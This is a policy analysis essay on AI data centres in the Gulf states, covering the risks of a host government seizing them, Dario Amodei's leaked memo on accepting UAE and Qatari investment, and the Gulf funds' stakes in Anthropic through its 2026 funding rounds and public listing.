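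Amodei's reply is that a host government could seize the data centre and use the AI inside it. An operator with some warning could presumably delete the weights, leaving the government with only the chips, which Washington could refuse to replace. Seizure would also end the host's hopes of attracting other American companies, and it seems unlikely in peacetime. If it did happen, however, the government would have a working copy of a very capable model for as long as the hardware lasted, without having to train one.

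Pressure from a host government is a more realistic worry than seizure of a data centre. Brookings notes that local law may let a government compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and that the host gains leverage as the company comes to depend on the site. The Diffusion Rule would have limited the damage from a dispute with a host by barring an American company from placing more than 7% of its computing power in any one middle-tier country, but BIS does not enforce that limit.

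Even if the host government leaves the data centres alone, thieves could steal the model weights and enemies could destroy the facilities. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organisation RAND told Transformer that companies should expect to find model weights "significantly harder" to secure abroad. Stolen weights would give a rival the whole model. China arguably already gets much of the benefit without stealing them. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy American models' abilities from their answers, though these copies are imperfect.

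CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* warned of the danger to the region's AI infrastructure as conflict loomed, and Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres confirmed the danger. The UAE's response is a network of smaller and better-protected sites, which Stan (2026) describes in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. Scattering the sites may make them less convenient for a single huge training run, though they can still answer users' requests well.

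Amodei worries less about the Gulf states than about China. His essay ranks four groups by how much he worries that they will misuse AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, including his own. He writes that most countries in the third group are less repressive than China and have no companies making frontier models.

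In a footnote, he grants that data centres in such countries could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them, and says they pose little risk "unless they are very large". He concludes only that "caution is warranted" with very large ones where the rule of law is weaker. This is much milder than saying that democracies should not hand over the supply chain, and it makes the dispute largely about the data centres' size.

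Amodei gives no number. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy do, writing in May 2025 with chips for Gulf companies in mind:

| Chips going to Gulf companies | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands over two to three years | A manageable risk |
| More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years | On the way to frontier-scale data centres |
| More than a million H100-equivalents to one company by 2027 | Possibly enough for the world's largest training cluster |

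Epoch estimates the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE at 253,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the second threshold. It projects about 2 million for the full gigawatt, twice the third threshold. The comparison is rough because American data centres have grown since 2025, so a million H100-equivalents will be less exceptional in 2028, and because American companies will operate Stargate UAE.

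### A cluster that only serves users

The first part of Stargate UAE may become something close to a cluster in Abu Dhabi that an American company operates to answer users' requests, not to train models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said at Davos that his company's first licensed chips would serve American customers such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

The security argument for hosting AI data centres in the Gulf is strong when an American company operates them, because the company answers to American courts and could notice missing racks and close suspicious accounts. Chinese labs could still use fake accounts to copy a model hosted there, but they could do the same if it were hosted in Virginia, so hosting it in the Gulf doesn't add to that risk.

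The argument about Chinese competition is weaker. If the aim is for Emiratis to use American models, OpenAI can sell them access from data centres elsewhere, with a delay that most would never notice. Hosting matters only if the UAE insists on having the computers at home, which it may well do. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, appeared beside Kwon in Malaysia and said of such arrangements that "this is probably as sovereign as it will get". If the UAE does insist, the United States is making a concession to win a customer, and it should ask what it gets in return.

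A ban on training removes only part of Anthropic's objection. The company's research software and training data can stay in America, and the UAE doesn't gain the ability to build better models. But the model weights still have to be in Abu Dhabi, where a thief could steal them or the government could seize them along with the chips. Amodei's fear that a host could take over the AI inside a data centre still fully applies to this cluster.

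The operator could reduce that risk by keeping its best model at home and serving an older one from Abu Dhabi. For similar reasons, the Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best published model. But few customers would be happy with the older model for long.

On these facts, the case for a modest cluster is fairly strong. Its operator could limit what it stores there and could withstand losing the site, and Amodei's own footnote seems to allow such a cluster. The case for a gigawatt cluster running the newest model is weaker, because the operator would lose far more if it had to leave and so would find it harder to refuse the host's demands.

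The real project is less safe than the example in two ways. G42, Sheikh Tahnoon's company, probably owns the chips, so it would keep them if OpenAI left. The July 2026 rule also does not restrict the chips to serving users, so G42 could use them to train its own model without applying for a new US licence.

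## Amodei's leaked memo and Gulf investment in Anthropic

Gulf investors owned part of Anthropic before the company asked them for money. In early 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake of nearly 8% in Anthropic to repay its customers. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers, and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* says Amodei cited national security. Emirati investors were allowed to buy, and in the main sale that March, ATIC Third International Investment, owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, paid about $500 million for more than half of the shares sold. Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property developer DAMAC, bought $50 million of FTX's shares the same year and now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

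The money from the sale of FTX's Anthropic shares went to FTX's creditors, and the shares carried no votes. Anthropic gained nothing from the sale and owed the buyers nothing. But if the company raises money directly from Gulf states, it may come to rely on them for more.

### The memo of July 2025

On 20 July 2025 Amodei told employees in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Wired obtained the message and published parts of it the next day, but the rest is not public.

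Amodei began by writing that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest. Benzinga quotes him as saying of this capital, "Without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier." The claim was plausible at the time, since Anthropic put its revenue that August at a little over $5 billion a year, a fraction of what a single gigawatt of data centre costs.

He then distinguished investment from data centres. Anthropic's supply-chain objection to Gulf data centres does not apply to shareholders, because owning shares would not give them chips to seize or model weights to copy. If Anthropic accepted only "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", he reasoned, the Gulf funds would share in its profits without gaining control over its technology.

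Amodei also blamed the failure of an attempt at collective restraint. Anthropic had pushed the government to stop all companies from building big data centres in the Gulf, since otherwise each company would gain by getting closer to Gulf governments than its rivals did. Amodei thought most of his competitors were now content to run their largest training jobs there. Anthropic would take Gulf money to make up some of the disadvantage but would still refuse to build there. The American Bazaar quotes him as saying, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

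Amodei conceded that the investments had two drawbacks. The first was that they would enrich "dictators", though The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reported that he called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a hard principle to run a business on. The second was that the investors might gain "soft power", because a company that hopes for their money in the next round will find it harder to refuse them a favour. Amodei feared that the largest sums might be available only to a company that granted such favours. He planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without granting any, which he expected to be many billions, and to refuse any favours the funds requested.

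### Whether the failed ban justifies taking the money

Amodei expected to be called a hypocrite. He argued in the memo that a company can consistently support a rule that bars everyone from doing something, and still reluctantly do it once the rule has failed and everyone else is doing it.

This is sound as a general principle. A shipping company may lobby for a ban on dirty fuel and keep burning it until the ban takes effect, because if it stopped alone, its rivals would take its routes and the air would be about as dirty as before. The excuse is valid when abstaining alone is expensive and does little good.

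Gulf investment comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. If Anthropic had turned MGX down, MGX would still have had the money and could have put more into Anthropic's competitors. Refusal would have deprived the UAE of a profitable investment but not slowed the country's AI plans much.

The principle does not quite describe what Anthropic did, though. Anthropic had wanted a rule about data centres, and after losing that argument it took Gulf investment. Its written position was also softer than the memo suggests. Its April 2025 comment to BIS asked for conditions on large sites, not a ban, although Anthropic may have asked for more in private. The memo makes better sense as an argument that rivals had gained an advantage in the Gulf and that Anthropic would compensate by recovering part of it in a less harmful way.

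Taken literally, Amodei's principle would also permit Gulf data centres, which the failed rule would have stopped. OpenAI had already agreed to use one, and a chief executive guided only by this principle could sign up for a gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi.

The supply-chain argument rules that out if one more company's data centre adds to the danger, which it probably does. A second frontier company in Abu Dhabi would put more chips and another set of weights within the UAE government's reach, whereas another dollar of Emirati money in a San Francisco company would do neither. So Amodei can defend the distinction between taking Gulf money and building data centres there, but only by comparing the harms. The failure of the ban adds little to that defence.

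Amodei's comparison of harms could favour a Gulf data centre, perhaps a small one at first, if American sites became so scarce that Anthropic risked being unable to compete. In the published excerpts, he does not say at what point Anthropic would reconsider, or promise that it never would.

### Whether money can be purely financial

Investors influence companies through votes, contractual rights and the prospect of further investment. Even if a company sells shares without votes or special rights, its executives may still think about who will fund the next round.

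Amodei's public essay of January 2026 took a milder line on large data centres in undemocratic countries than his memo had, and MGX co-led an Anthropic funding round the next month. The change in tone is weak evidence of investor influence. A chief executive might soften his language to keep an investor friendly, but people usually write more carefully for the public than for colleagues, and the essay still treated those countries as a possible threat.

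Anthropic published a paper on competition with China in May 2026, the same month MGX invested in the company again. Biddle notes that Anthropic seldom acknowledges Abu Dhabi's stake in public, and the paper did not acknowledge it either. Soft power could explain the omission, but a paper about China might have left out the stake anyway.

Amodei's test for himself was whether Anthropic would refuse a request from the funds. No such request has become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the funds asked for nothing or asked and were refused.

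### The charge of hypocrisy

The press mostly treated the memo as a climbdown. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) called it an "ethical reversal", and Futurism took it as a sign that AI companies with ethical reputations were giving up their principles to pay for infrastructure. The Decoder presented it alongside Amodei's earlier statement that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

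The charge that Anthropic reversed its position is only partly right. The company refused investment from Saudi Arabia in 2024, while the memo named the UAE and Qatar. None of Anthropic's three later funding announcements lists a Saudi fund, so the refusal may still stand.

If national security ruled out Saudi money, as that defence holds, it is hard to see why it did not rule out Emirati money too. American export rules put both countries in group D:4 at the time, and G42, one of MGX's founding partners, had until recently worked with Huawei. The excerpts do not explain why Saudi and Emirati money were treated differently.

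The other accusation is that Anthropic warns the world about authoritarian governments while making them richer. Amodei admitted this, so the only question is whether the benefit was worth it. He thinks a safety-minded company does more good by staying at the frontier than by turning down Gulf investment and falling behind. Readers have no reason to accept this argument if they doubt that Anthropic makes AI safer or think it could have raised the money elsewhere.

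An Anthropic spokesperson told Wired that the company had always wanted the supply chain for frontier models to be on American soil, and that it also served customers in the Middle East under its usage policy. The statement restated the company's position on data centres and sales but did not address soft power, which was the more serious worry in Amodei's memo.

### What the Gulf funds bought

The first investment after the leak came within about six weeks. On 3 September 2025, The Peninsula's *QIA participates in Anthropic's Series F fundraise of $13bn* (2025) reported that the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), the country's sovereign wealth fund, had invested, one of 22 investors Anthropic named in the round. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a larger round, which MGX co-led and QIA also joined. In May, Anthropic (2026) listed MGX but not QIA among the significant investors in its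 next round, although Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that QIA took part. The announcements do not include the amount either fund invested.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, and they closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at $1.27 trillion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that MGX bought more shares in the offering.

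| Date | Amount raised from all investors | Anthropic's valuation | Gulf state funds taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX as a co-leader, QIA |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, and QIA according to Zawya |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion in the public offering | about $1.1 trillion at the offer price | MGX |

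MGX held some Anthropic stock before the February round, according to Varghese. The shares may have come from the FTX sale, since Mubadala is MGX's other founding partner.

An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake at the first day's closing price. The stake must have been worth more than the gain, so MGX owned at least 1.6% of Anthropic. The shares fell 8.5% the next day, to $88.91, which would have cut the gain by $1.7 billion or more.

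That profit quantifies the first drawback Amodei conceded. $20 billion is two-thirds of the reported cost of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, so Anthropic's success could in principle help pay for the kind of data centre it opposes. But Abu Dhabi was not short of cash, and a lack of money never held the campus back. The gain makes its government somewhat richer but doesn't change much of what it can do.

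MGX has also co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI, its fifth follow-on investment in that company. OpenAI's ties to the UAE include a data centre as well as investment, whereas Anthropic has announced no data centre there.

### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Anthropic raised $108 billion from all its investors across its three private rounds, about as much as Amodei thought was available from the Gulf alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, found that by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion in its history and still had $131 billion. The listing and a private sale alongside it then brought in about $117 billion more, after fees.

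Anthropic could probably have reached the end of 2026 without Gulf investment, but in July 2025 Amodei could not have known that revenue would be running at $47 billion a year by May 2026, or that investors would keep paying higher prices. Cash in the bank also helps a company sign contracts for computing power years ahead. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from the end of September.

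The argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money is weakest for the November purchase. Gulf News, citing Bloomberg, reported that investors had ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, so Anthropic would have sold every share without MGX. But refusing MGX would have achieved little by then, because once shares trade on an exchange, any fund that was turned away, including a Saudi one, can buy them from another shareholder the same day.

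A public listing also weakens the soft power that worried Amodei, because the company can sell shares to anybody instead of relying on a few investors able to put in very large sums. MGX could still sell its stake in anger, but that stake would be a small part of a trillion-dollar company.

### Votes, information and computing power

Anthropic's new charter leaves outside shareholders with little formal power. The company has five classes of common stock and sold only one, Class A, to the public, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Class A shares MGX bought in the offering carry votes, unlike the shares FTX held. But according to Zinner, working from the final prospectus, all Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general vote. A single share held by the seven founders' company has the other 50.1%.

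The general vote fills three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees set up to keep the company to its public mission, elects the other four. Even if MGX bought every Class A share, it therefore could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. In terms of voting power, the investment is about as close to purely financial as ordinary stock can be.

Contracts can give investors power that their shares do not. Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, Amazon and Google, hold stock with no general vote, but Zinner notes that suppliers who invest in Anthropic have agreements governing when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. MGX and QIA are not known to rent computers to Anthropic, and none of the three funding announcements mentions a board seat or a veto for either.

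Less is known about what the Gulf funds were told. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing's 33 exhibits include an investors' rights agreement. Such agreements usually entitle big shareholders in a private company to regular accounts, usually until the company lists and has to publish them. It is unclear what information MGX or QIA received before then. The question matters more for MGX, because it also owns parts of OpenAI and xAI and could learn things about one company that would be useful to another. MGX's directors discussed revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, but Anthropic had been publishing its revenue figures all year, so the discussion does not show that MGX had inside information.

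Anthropic appears to have kept to its position on computing power. In May 2026 it listed agreements with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another 5, and with Elon Musk's SpaceX for the use of its Colossus data centres in the United States. It mentioned no site in the Gulf, but it also did not say where the Amazon and Google capacity would be. Both companies sell Claude through their cloud services and can now take chips into the UAE without a licence, so some of Anthropic's models could end up running in the Gulf without Anthropic building anything there. However, a cloud company answering local customers' requests is very different from the giant training clusters that Amodei warned about.

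MGX owns shares in SpaceX, so Abu Dhabi also earns a little from the computers that Anthropic rents at the American sites. Those computers remain under American law and far from Emirati officials who might want to seize them, which is the distinction Amodei drew in the memo.
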